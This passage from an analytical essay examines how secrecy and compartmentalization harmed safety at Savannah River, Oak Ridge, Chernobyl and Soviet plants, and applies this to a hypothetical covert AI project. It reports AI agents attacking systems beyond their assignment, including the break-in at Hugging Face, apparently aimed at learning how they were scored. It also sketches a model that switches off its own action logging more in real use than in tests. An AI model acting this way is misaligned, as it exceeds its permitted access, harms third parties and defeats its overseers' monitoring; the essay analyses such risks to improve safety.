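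The reports do not seem to have circulated widely. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the commission, told reporters that he did not recall hearing of many of the incidents. Robert Seamans, who had led its successor agency, speculated about why local managers and officials kept such news to themselves. They might have wanted to avoid worrying administrators, drawing blame to the operators, alarming people living nearby, or giving the impression that the plants could not supply enough plutonium and tritium. Goodwin adds that an obsession with secrecy, left over from the Second World War and the Cold War, obstructed the flow of information even within the defense agencies. But most of the motives Seamans suggested would also apply to managers at an ordinary chemical plant.

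Others denied that there had been a cover-up. Remick (1988), the vice chairman of a safety committee that advised the plant, pointed out in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* that the plant had run a formal system for reporting reactor incidents since 1967 and sent the department daily and monthly reports. He explained that the supervisor had drawn up the list because the committee wanted the staff to learn from past incidents, and that the plant had shown it to the committee in 1986 and later to a National Academy of Sciences panel. None of the 30 incidents had caused a radiation injury.

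Remick had helped oversee the plant and so had a reputation to defend, but the department's retraction supports him on the main point. Unnamed department officials gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates*. They claimed that Du Pont had consistently failed to reveal the full extent of structural and maintenance problems, though they also had a reason to blame someone else. In any case, Remick does not answer Peach's complaint, because he discusses the small power rise of August 10 but leaves out the unexplained discrepancy three days earlier.

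Several of the failures had little to do with secrecy. A second Du Pont employee could have checked the engineer's calculation without learning anything sensitive, and the department could have telephoned its own advisory committee. Officials also withheld information that was not secret. William Lawless, a department engineer at Savannah River, wrote an unclassified report that criticized how the plant stored nuclear waste. His superiors decided not to finalize it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste*, Lawless said this kept experts outside the department from evaluating the report. His former superior replied that the information was too old and that Du Pont had already acted on some of its recommendations.

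Publicity did not fix the problem either. In September 1989, a year after the hearing, the plant's new contractor discovered that someone had disabled a safety alarm on the P-reactor because it was annoying. The alarm warned of faults in the cooling-water pumps, and five other people had known it was off. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990) describes similar complacency at other weapons plants, and a department that put production before safety and relied heavily on its contractors' judgment. One senior official compared the attitude of some department managers to the one in the space program before the *Challenger* accident. The space shuttle flew in public view, so an organization can develop this attitude without secrecy.

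Secrecy probably had more effect on how long the faults lasted. Remick thought the reactors had fallen behind the outside world partly because they were unusual, and partly because of security restrictions and complacency. Congress had decided in the early 1950s to keep military nuclear plants separate from civilian ones, which left the department answering only to itself for the safety of the military plants. In 1981, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a department task force recommended better training in reactor technology. The department's inspectors repeated the recommendation in 1986, and it was still outstanding when Peach testified.

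The department moved faster once outsiders were involved. After Chernobyl, Herrington asked the National Academy of Sciences and its research arm to examine the weapons reactors. The National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987) came from a committee whose experience was mainly with commercial and naval reactors. The committee read incident reports and visited the sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), it concluded that a severe accident was possible and that neither the department nor its contractors fully understood how the reactors would behave in one. Even before the committee published, the department cut power at Savannah River to 45% of capacity. Congress created an independent safety board for the weapons plants the following year.

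Because Savannah River was classified but not covert, Congress could send auditors, a newspaper could ask questions and the Energy Secretary could hire critics from the commercial industry. A covert plant with the same management would have had the same faults, but fewer people would have been able to object to them.

### What publication did for nuclear accidents

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It can happen when too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place, and can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation. The safe amount depends partly on the shape of the container, since a narrow vessel can safely hold a solution that would start a chain reaction in a wide one.

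*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 accidents. Thirty-eight occurred during experiments or in research reactors. The other 22 occurred in plants that processed nuclear material, where the staff were trying to avoid a chain reaction. Those 22 accidents killed nine people. Thirteen of them were in the Soviet Union or Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. Seven of the 13 happened at Mayak, a weapons-material complex in the Urals.

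These counts do not show whose plants were safer, because a country that processed more material, in more vessels and over more years, would have more accidents even if it took the same care. They also include only the accidents that somebody recognized and recorded.

The first accident on the list almost went unrecorded. In March 1953 two operators at Mayak transferred plutonium solution into a vessel that already held some, although the log showed it as empty. The operator beside the vessel saw the solution foam and felt that the vessel was hot. Neither had training in criticality. They poured the solution into other vessels, finished their shift and told nobody. An investigation began only after the operator who had stood beside the vessel fell ill two days later.

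Mayak's engineers then had to learn from their own accidents. After another accident killed an operator in 1957, they built a small facility to measure how much uranium solution different vessels could safely hold, because nobody in Russia had experimental results that applied directly. On January 2, 1958, four experimenters decided to save time by tipping a partly full vessel instead of draining it. As three of them lifted it, the solution changed shape and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it, which set off a chain reaction. The three died within a week, and the fourth, who had stood a few meters away, later went blind.

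Measurements from abroad might have made that experiment unnecessary, but specialists were only beginning to compile such data in the late 1950s, so an open Soviet program might have had to run it anyway. Americans could have learned from the Soviet Union too. Mayak had already had three accidents by June 1958, when the first American process accident occurred at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Uranium solution leaked unnoticed through a valve, collected in a drum and exposed seven people to significant doses. If the Americans had known about Mayak's wide vessels and unreliable logs, they might have looked harder for places where solution could collect.

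American weapons sites were also classified, but their specialists published accounts of accidents. William Stratton of Los Alamos compiled the first edition of the review in 1967. Hugh Paxton, who had worked there with him, recalled that publishing the details of one serious accident at the laboratory had revealed obscure causes. A classified program can describe how an accident happened while keeping its weapon designs secret. This would be much harder for a covert program, because an accident report would show that the program exists.

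The Russian record reached foreign specialists only in the 1990s, and the first version contained errors. *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia* (Vargo 1999) relied on notes from a talk and discussion at a 1997 training course. From the dose given there, Vargo inferred that the operator who fell ill in 1953 should have died within a week. McLaughlin and colleagues, half of whom were Russian, went back to the original notes and questioned people who knew about the accidents, sometimes for hours. They reported that the man had lost both legs and lived for another 35 years. Vargo also listed only one Russian accident outside the process plants, a recent one that his hosts were reluctant to discuss, whereas the later review lists six.

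The same record shows that a closed program can improve. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one process accident a year. From the mid-1960s, the rate fell to about one every ten years in each country, although the Soviet Union was not sharing its record. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the drop to lessons from earlier accidents, safer vessels and full-time criticality specialists. Before 1953 nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes, and by 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them.

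Openness did not always prevent accidents either. In 1964 an operator died at Wood River Junction, a commercial American plant that had been running for 131 days without a visit from its regulator. He had poured a concentrated uranium solution into a wide tank because he mistook the bottle for one with hardly any uranium. The Japanese accident came in 1999, more than 30 years after Stratton's first edition.

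Publication therefore looks useful but not essential when people can learn about a hazard from repeated, local accidents. Soviet managers could lose several workers, study what had gone wrong and buy better vessels. An AI project might learn from minor failures in the same way. But it could not rely on this if its first serious failure were one that nobody could contain. It would then need to hear about the danger from somebody else beforehand.

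### Measuring the loss from secret inventions

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measures something that is usually hard to measure, which is what people would have done with inventions that were kept secret from them. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25 of those filed. Inventors who disclosed them risked losing their patent rights and going to prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once when the war ended, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

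NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019) explains that the secret inventions were more important on average than the public ones, so a simple comparison of the two would have been misleading. Gross measured how often later patents cited each secret patent relative to public ones from the same year and technical field. He then compared that difference between patents filed early in the war, which stayed secret longer, and those filed late. If secrecy discourages people from building on an invention, the patents that stayed secret longest should have the fewest citations relative to their public counterparts.

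He found this for inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Two checks make explanations other than secrecy less likely. The gap does not appear in applications that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret, or in firms' citations of their own patents, which secrecy should not affect. The gap was largest in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that the country lost a few years of follow-on work but did not lose the inventions permanently.

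Gross found no detectable effect for the wartime research contractors. The patent office sometimes allowed them to share a secret invention with reliable people who needed it, which may have preserved much of the benefit. The results do not prove this, because contractors differed from other firms in many ways. A hidden AI project could copy the arrangement by admitting a few trusted laboratories, but each one would have to know that the project exists.

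Gross measured new inventions, not the discovery of faults. But engineers who build on a design often find out where it fails, so secrecy probably delays criticism as well. That delay could be larger or smaller than 15%, and patent citations can't show which. He also found that the secrecy orders seem to have worked, since new technical terms from secret patents appeared much more often in books and other patents once the orders ended. A government that wants to hide something would therefore have a reason to accept the drawbacks of secrecy.

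### What outsiders have found in AI

Publicly known AI developers can let outsiders test their models, and these testers sometimes find alarming behavior. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it had tested before release with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

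OpenAI may have seen similar behavior in its own tests, but the institute's figures give everyone else a measurement from people who had no product to launch. A state with a hidden AI project could give a government institute security clearance to do the same testing, as some secret programs have done with independent reviewers. But it would lose the testers it could not clear, and nobody outside could check whether it had acted on the results.

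Developers also depend on tests that other people use. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems for AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 27.6% of the set, 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory as well as skill. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, published a corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems.

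Outsiders were only partly responsible for these corrections, since Epoch was revising its own benchmark. But many laboratories had run the tests and published their scores, which made odd results easier to notice. The errors show how long mistakes can survive in tests that a whole field relies on, although they did not hide a misaligned model, because both benchmarks measure capability and not alignment. A hidden project can download the corrected versions, but the tests it writes for its own system, perhaps its most important ones, would probably contain errors too, and only its own staff could find them.

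In July 2026, outsiders noticed a failure before the developer knew it was responsible. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, and it then moved to contain them.

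Hugging Face's disclosure shows that the victim of an AI system's misbehavior can be the first to make it public, though it does not prove that OpenAI would otherwise have missed the attack. Once the attack was public, OpenAI could ask for help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation scored them.

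If a hidden project's agents did something similar, the victim could still notice and announce the attack, and the project's staff might recognize their own system from the announcement. But the victim would not know whom to warn, and the staff could not compare records with the victim or invite METR to investigate without revealing the project. They would have to work out on their own what the agents had been trying to do.

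### Reading without being read

A covert project can use everything that others publish, including research papers, benchmarks, open models and accident reports. This is a serious objection to the idea that hiding cuts it off from outside review. Soviet engineers in the 1950s had no comparable supply of foreign accident reports. A hidden project might know nearly as much about alignment in general as a public one.

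Savannah River shows that access to published safety rules is not enough. The commercial rule for reactor start-ups was public, and it would have required the operators to stop when the prediction failed, but Du Pont and the department did not apply it to their reactors. A regulator would have enforced the rule. Without one, the decision to follow it was left to the people it would slow down. A disciplined project can hold itself to outside rules, but the managers who most need an outsider are also the least likely to do this.

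Even under the commercial rule, the operators would not have learned what was wrong. They needed somebody who knew that this reactor had stood idle for four months with tritium decaying inside it, a combination new even to Savannah River. A hidden AI project would have the same trouble with faults that come from its own training data, methods or use of the finished system. Outside researchers who publish a method for detecting deception in the models they have studied cannot say whether it works on a model they have never seen.

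The project's staff also can't discuss their work openly with outside researchers. If they misunderstand a published method, its inventor will not correct them. They could send general questions through a university as a cover, which might help with simple matters. But getting a useful answer about a strange result usually requires sharing details that would reveal the project.

How much a hidden project loses by forgoing outside review and publication depends on how closely its system resembles public ones. If it copied an open model and changed little, outside findings about that model would mostly apply, and the project would lose little by staying silent. Further training could introduce new faults, but the staff would have a good idea of the old ones. A project that used unfamiliar methods, or trained a system more capable than any public one, would get less help from published research.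 A treaty could reduce that help further. If other countries obeyed a ban on training the most capable systems, their researchers would only have models weaker than the hidden project's to study.

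## Restricted information between teams

A project that cannot ask outsiders for help has to rely on what its own staff know, and compartmentalization limits how much of that they can share. It can prevent designers from telling operators how a system might fail, teams that build parts of the same system from exchanging information, and staff from warning whoever decides whether the work continues. Warnings also fail to reach decision-makers even where no secrecy rules block them, as Savannah River's little-read incident reports suggest.

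### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project designed its bombs at Los Alamos and enriched its uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope the bomb needed, and the Oak Ridge plants separated it from the rest. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* reports that the town had 75,000 people by the summer of 1945, with about one guard or police officer for every 12 residents.

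*Los Alamos From Below*, a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave decades later, describes how secrecy affected safety at Oak Ridge. Feynman recalled that senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the workers below them did not know what they were making. The plant kept failing to measure how much uranium-235 its samples contained, even though Los Alamos had sent instructions. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, said he would have to go and watch. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos, but Segrè insisted.

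According to Richard Feynman, Emilio Segrè visited the Oak Ridge plant and saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified, and they said yes. He then asked whether it would explode. The question alarmed the staff, and the Army took their alarm as proof that it should not have let any information reach them.

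The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium, so a chain reaction in a solution might need less than a tenth of that amount, perhaps a hundredth. Los Alamos knew about the effect of water but not how the plant moved and stored its uranium. Segrè noticed the danger because he knew the physics and went to the plant, where people were moving the containers.

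Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe amounts, one for solutions and one for dry powder, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found that the danger was greater than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed many boxes of uranium in one room but had missed the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks had to count as one. The fairly simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart.

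The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman thought people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood them. He told the colonel that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety, a sentence Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies, and added "unless they are fully informed as to how it works". The colonel thought it over for five minutes and agreed.

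The engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. A few months later they asked Feynman to check the new drawings, which he could barely read. He pointed at a symbol, hoping to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and found a fault, which they could do only because somebody had explained to them what a chain reaction needs.

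It is uncertain how much of this happened as Feynman told it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms in its biography of him that he helped Oak Ridge engineers work out how to store material without a criticality accident, and the National Park Service says he worked briefly on nuclear safety there. Neither confirms the conversation with the colonel or what the Army had overlooked, and both may rely partly on Feynman's own stories. He told this one for laughs, with himself as the hero, and admitted that he tried to undo anything secret. He also claimed that the plant "would have blown up", but a chain reaction in a tank of solution would more likely have irradiated the people near it, as in the later accidents at Mayak. Since the plant had only tiny amounts of purified uranium when Segrè visited, somebody else might have spotted the problem before it could hurt anyone.

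If the outline is right, the case shows a weakness in the need-to-know rule itself. The workers needed to know how much solution they could safely put in one place, so applying the rule correctly would have meant telling them. But the people applying it didn't know about the hazard, so they couldn't see that the workers needed the information. Explaining the hazard did not remove the danger permanently, because Oak Ridge had a criticality accident in 1958, long after the physics was familiar there.

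### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, General Groves was the only person who knew about the entire project. In principle, then, only he could have connected the Army's figures, the physics and the layout of the plant. But he was an engineer running an enormous construction program, and he could have had access to a fact about slow neutrons without noticing that it mattered for a storeroom in Tennessee.

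Groves had reasons for his rule, though scientists' memoirs tend to make it look foolish. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) notes that later histories have made much of the scientists' brilliant performance at Los Alamos, whereas Groves understood that their crucial work was only one of many essential components of the project. He was responsible for whole factories and for tens of thousands of people who might reveal secrets outside work, which gave him reasons for strictness that a physicist in a fenced laboratory could easily overlook. Extending Oppenheimer's colloquia to Oak Ridge's whole workforce, for example, would have ended the secrecy.

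Even at Los Alamos, some staff did not know what their work was for. The Army sent young men with engineering ability to run IBM punched-card machines, which calculated how much energy the bomb would release, but nobody told them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then took over the group, and Oppenheimer persuaded the security staff to let Feynman explain the work. The group finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times its earlier rate. Its members invented better methods and no longer needed supervision at night. When they found an error in a stack of cards, they worked out how far it could have spread and recalculated only the cards around it.

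The explanation was probably not the only reason the group improved. The previous manager had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone, so a new boss would have helped anyway. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. But how it handled errors is relevant to safety, because people who don't know what a calculation is for can hardly tell which mistakes matter.

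### The control rods at Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 is a better-documented case of designers knowing something that operators did not. The main source is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's safety advisers revised their 1986 account and reprinted a critical report by a Soviet commission. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so if it boils into steam or something displaces it, more neutrons remain and the chain reaction speeds up.

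Operators slowed the reactor by lowering control rods into it from above. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of most rods. Its purpose was to keep water out of the space that a rod left behind when operators raised it, which made the rod more effective. It also had a dangerous side effect when a rod started from the very top:

1. With a rod fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, which was 7 meters high. Above and below the graphite were 1.25 meters of water.
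2. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to descend. They needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.
3. The graphite moved down first and pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the chain reaction there sped up. The absorbing part of the rod had only just entered the top.
4. In such a large core, the top and bottom behaved almost like separate reactors, so slowing the reaction at the top did little to restrain it at the bottom.
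5. The extra heat turned more water into steam, which increased the reaction again.

According to the Soviet commission's reconstruction, the fuel then overheated and burst, broke several of the tubes around it and released enough steam to lift the reactor's cover. The rising cover jammed the control rods about halfway down.

The side effect was dangerous only when too many rods were near the top. Operators tracked this with the "operating reactivity margin", which is the control-rod capacity still inside the core, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. Later research found that with a margin of about 30 rods, pressing the button slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, the rods removed less than one dollar of reactivity in the first six seconds. With seven, they added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Engineers later calculated from the plant's data tapes that the margin was about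 eight just before the accident.

The IAEA advisers thought the rods probably contributed decisively to the accident, but they were not certain of the cause. A failing pump or a broken fuel channel could have started a nearly identical accident. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button. But both groups agreed that the rods were flawed and that people had known about the flaw.

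### Who knew about the rods

The first serious warning came from the oldest RBMK reactor, unit 1 at Leningrad, where an accident released radioactivity on November 30, 1975. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The ministry responsible for the design set up a commission, which recommended new calculations to check whether emergency shutdown was adequate. Its recommendations make sense only if its members suspected the reactor itself. The Kurchatov Institute, which managed the science of the RBMK, called for a faster shutdown system. Neither the calculations nor the faster system followed before 1986. The people in charge of running the other RBMKs never learned the real causes of the accident, and the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad.

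After the Leningrad accident, new regulations required operators to get the chief engineer's permission to run with a reactivity margin below 26 rods, and to shut the reactor down below 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other plants thought these limits were meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. He had good reason to blame the designers, but the IAEA advisers also concluded that the operators did not know a low margin could make the reactor unstable or the emergency rods harmful. Chernobyl's operators had been given the limits without being told why they mattered for safety, which is how the colonel had wanted to handle Oak Ridge.

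A rule given without a reason is easy to break when it gets in the way. Chernobyl's staff also ran the reactor with a margin below 15 rods for several hours on April 25. The rule was hard to obey in any case, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The control system gave no alarm when the margin fell too low.

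In startup tests late in 1983, physicists at the first Ignalina reactor, in Lithuania, saw directly that lowering the rods could briefly increase the reaction. Startup tests at Chernobyl's unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, showed the same effect. The scientific manager called it extremely dangerous and predicted that more analysis would reveal further dangerous situations. The chief design engineer told all the RBMK plants about the effect, promised to change the design, and recommended that operators never fully raise more than 150 of the 211 rods. That limit would still have allowed the margin to fall to between three and five, and no plant adopted it. The design also stayed the same. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

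The other plants did not receive the 1975 warning. They did receive the one in 1983, as did the people with the power to act, but nobody redesigned the rod, introduced a new rule or properly trained the operators. Better communication alone might therefore not have prevented the disaster.

The test was another chance to connect the facts. It was meant to show whether a turbine could briefly power the pumps as it slowed down. The plant's managers treated it as an electrical test, and the regulations did not require them to ask the reactor's designers or the regulator for approval. The designers knew what the rods could do and the plant's staff knew they were about to run the reactor in an unusual state, but nobody was required to put these facts together.

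The officials who approved the reactor also lacked full information about it. Soviet rules required the designers to list every departure from the safety regulations in the plant's safety report, but the 1991 commission found many departures and no such list. Three state committees approved the report in 1975. One of them, the committee for nuclear safety, belonged until 1984 to the ministry responsible for the design.

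The Soviet delegation kept withholding information after the Chernobyl accident. In August 1986 it told experts in Vienna that operators had broken the rules in an extremely unlikely combination of ways, but didn't mention the side effect of the control rods. Western analysts couldn't reproduce the power surge from the causes they had heard about, so they suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts confirmed this in 1987. The IAEA advisers still thought the operators had acted badly, especially in changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power level. But the advisers withdrew several accusations because some of the operators' actions were not against the rules at the time.

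Chernobyl was a known civilian power station, so secrecy explains only part of this. Splitting reactor design and operation between two ministries would have caused trouble in any country, and the IAEA advisers mostly blamed poor attitudes to safety at every level. The false explanation of the Leningrad accident is closer to what a covert program would do. It left Chernobyl's operators worse off than if they had heard nothing, because operators at a plant with sound fuel channels would have seen no reason to worry.

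### How often would anyone see the whole hazard?

At Oak Ridge, somebody had to combine three facts before the danger became visible. A small model shows why this matters. Suppose that a hazard is visible only to a person who has m separate facts, and that each of n people has access to a random share q of all the facts in the project. One person has all m facts with probability qᵐ. The chance that at least one of the n people does is then

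1 − (1 − qᵐ)ⁿ

In an illustrative case, 50 people each see a random 20% of the facts. The chance that at least one of them sees every fact needed to recognize a hazard is 87% if it takes two facts, 33% if it takes three and 8% if it takes four. Compartments therefore do much more harm when a hazard is complicated than when it is simple.

Restricting access also does more damage than cutting staff. For a hazard that takes three facts to recognize, halving the staff from 50 to 25 lowers the chance that at least one person has all three from 33% to 18%. Halving everyone's access instead, from 20% to 10%, lowers it to 5%. To raise the chance from 33% to 87% by hiring alone, the project would need about 254 people, more than the entire cleared pool in the earlier example.

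The project could also appoint one integrator with access to everything, who would have all the facts needed to recognize a hazard, however many that takes. If she recognizes the danger 70% of the time, adding her to the 50 others raises the chance that someone does from 33% to about 80% when it takes three facts, and from 8% to about 72% when it takes four. These gains depend heavily on the 70% figure. An integrator like Groves, who has the access but lacks the specialist knowledge or the time, might recognize the danger closer to 5% of the time and would add very little.

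One problem with assuming random access is that, in real compartments, people on the same team see much the same facts. Suppose the project has five teams, each with its own fifth of the facts and no overlap. Each person still sees 20% of the facts, but nobody can see a hazard unless one team has all the facts about it. If the facts are scattered at random, the chance that one team has them all is 20% for a hazard involving two facts and 4% for one involving three, compared with 87% and 33% under random access. In practice, managers usually put related work in the same team, which raises these chances but doesn't help with hazards that arise where one team's work meets another's.

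The model also leaves out conversation. If one member of each of the five teams attends a weekly meeting, the people in the room together have access to every fact in the project, which is the argument for Oppenheimer's colloquia. But somebody has to mention the relevant facts without knowing they are relevant, and that is more likely in a long, rambling discussion than in a formal briefing. The model doesn't cover what happens once a person can see the hazard, either. The 1983 tests showed that people can see a danger and still fail to act on it.

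### Separate teams in an AI project

In an AI project, one team may choose the training data and another may design the reward, the score that training pushes the system to increase. A third may test the finished model, and a fourth may keep logs of what the model does in real use. Managers can give sensible reasons for keeping each team's work from the others.

Suppose testers give a new model 1,000 tasks, and in two of them it switches off the software that records its actions. The testers decide this is rare enough to tolerate. Meanwhile, the team that looks after the logs finds gaps in the records of 30 out of every 1,000 real tasks and blames an unreliable server. Neither team has much reason to worry, but anyone who saw both figures would ask why the recording stops 15 times as often in real use as in tests.

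The server may be causing the gaps in the logs, which the staff could check by running the previous model on it. If the gaps nearly vanish, the new model is probably causing them. It may be able to tell tests from real work, or the tests may not resemble the work. The reward team might then explain that the model lost points during training for every error in its log, so an empty log lost none. Staff who see the test results and the logs together know there is a problem, and if they also see the reward design, they have a good idea how to fix it. If the project keeps all three apart, nobody will think of trying the previous model on the server.

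It is hard to tell from outside how strictly AI companies separate such information. The former researcher who spoke to Harris and Harris in 2025 described laboratories cracking down on staff contact with the government, not on contact between teams. That account suggests that companies worry about what their employees say, but it does not show that any of their safety researchers has been unable to see something important.

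The Hugging Face attack of 2026 is an indirect example. The victim knew about the break-in and OpenAI had the agents' records, but OpenAI took four days to connect the records to the break-in, even with the attack in the news. Internal restrictions may not have contributed to the delay, since so many agents leave a lot of records to search.

A project could use an AI system as its integrator. It could read every team's records without tiring, would be less likely than a new employee to reveal them to outsiders, and would find some connections that people miss. However, if it were a copy of the model under examination, it might share that model's faults or conceal them. It would also give one system access to all the project's secrets, which is what compartments exist to prevent.

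### What compartments protect

Los Alamos also provides a good argument for restricting information between teams. Free discussion there helped the physicists solve their problems, but it also let a spy among them learn far more than his own task required. When Feynman's wife died, he borrowed a car from his friend Klaus Fuchs to get to Albuquerque. Fuchs was using the same car to carry the laboratory's secrets to Soviet intelligence.

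At Los Alamos, Feynman took documents out of locked cabinets and desks to prove that the locks were useless. After the war, a colleague who was reviewing documents for release got tired of walking to the library and had copies of all of them put in nine cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed the combination, the mathematical constant e, which opened all nine. Like an integrator, the colleague needed to see everything to do his job well, and this made his office the best target for a thief at Los Alamos.

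An AI project has similar secrets, and it can limit the loss from any one leak if no single expert knows them all. Compartments also limit sabotage, because someone who can change only one part of the training data has fewer ways to plant a hidden flaw than someone who can change the data, the reward and the tests. Likewise, a misaligned AI agent working inside the project can do less damage if it has access only to what its task requires.

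Some compartments improve safety. If the people who train a model have never seen the test questions, they cannot train it to answer them, deliberately or by accident. A project might therefore hide the questions from the training team but share the results with everyone.

The model can be used to compare the security benefits of restricting information with the harm to safety. Suppose a thief needs three facts to use a secret, just as a person needs three facts to recognize a hazard. The hazard comes to light if any one of 50 people has all three of its facts, while the theft succeeds only if the one spy among them has all three facts he needs.

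| Share of facts each person can see | Chance that someone on a staff of 50 can see the hazard | Chance that a lone spy has the whole secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 96% | 6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

On these assumptions, moving from very strict compartments to moderate ones makes a project much safer and only slightly less secure. Opening everything to everyone adds hardly any more safety and gives a spy access to all of it. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for moderate compartments, because part of a secret can be worth stealing and several spies can pool what they know. With five spies who can each see 20%, the chance that they have all three facts between them is about 30%. Even so, the comparison suggests that a project can share more than a cautious security officer would like without losing much security, particularly if it starts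 with facts about hazards that are of little use to a thief.

A covert project's most important secret is that the state is training a forbidden AI system, and dividing up the technical work does not hide this. Like Oak Ridge, the project would have to hide its purpose from most of its workers, perhaps by telling them that they were building a smaller, permitted system. They would then look for the faults of a smaller system. If the model did something that only a much more capable system should be able to do, they would probably put it down to a mistake in the test.

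A project could instead stay small enough for everyone to know everything. With 40 people, the problem of facts being scattered between teams would largely disappear, but only those 40 people could look for flaws. The project could not easily avoid both problems, because each person it added would have to either learn the whole secret or work without some of the facts.

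## The threat of discovery, haste and hidden accidents

A hidden project that finds a fault has to decide whether fixing it is worth the extra risk of discovery. After an accident, the state may have to choose between warning people and keeping the project secret.

### Two reasons to hurry

Known projects hurry too, usually because a rival might finish first. That pressure eases if the rival stops, falls behind or agrees to slow down. A hidden project would still face the threat of discovery after everyone else had stopped, and that threat may grow, because a treaty that stopped the others would also lead people to look for violators. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, member states would track AI chips, and the United States and China would also each run their own checks. Countries that found a violation could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project.

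A project can also track a rival's progress more easily than it can detect an informant. AI developers often publish test scores, so the project can estimate how far ahead or behind it is, but it might not learn that someone has disclosed its existence until inspectors arrive.

### How long a hidden project would wait

Suppose that a hidden project has a system it could use today, but that it could first spend s more months on safety work. The chance that the system is misaligned is now m₀, and safety work removes a share k of the remaining risk each month, so after s months the risk is m₀e⁻ᵏˢ. The discovery hazard, h, is the chance per month that somebody exposes the project, given that nobody has yet. The project is therefore still secret after s months with probability e⁻ʰˢ. Its leaders value success with an aligned system at 1, discovery at 0 and a misaligned system at −L. The expected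 value of waiting s months is then

e⁻ʰˢ × (1 − (1 + L)m₀e⁻ᵏˢ)

To find the best moment to stop, the leaders can compare what one more month would gain and lose. Call the remaining risk m. Another month removes about km of it, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1 + L, because it replaces a loss of L with a gain of 1. The gain is therefore k(1 + L)m. The month also brings a chance h of losing everything the project is worth at that point, which is 1 − (1 + L)m. As the risk falls, there is less left to remove and more to lose. Gain and loss are equal when

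m = h / ((h + k)(1 + L))

The project does best to stop waiting once its risk falls to this level, or immediately if its risk is already lower. For illustration, the following table assumes a starting risk of 50% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each month (k = 0.10).

| Discovery hazard per month | Wait and accepted risk if L = 0 | Wait and accepted risk if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
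| 1% | 17 months, 9% | 24 months, 4.5% |
| 5% | 4 months, 33% | 11 months, 17% |
| 10% | No wait, 50% | 7 months, 25% |

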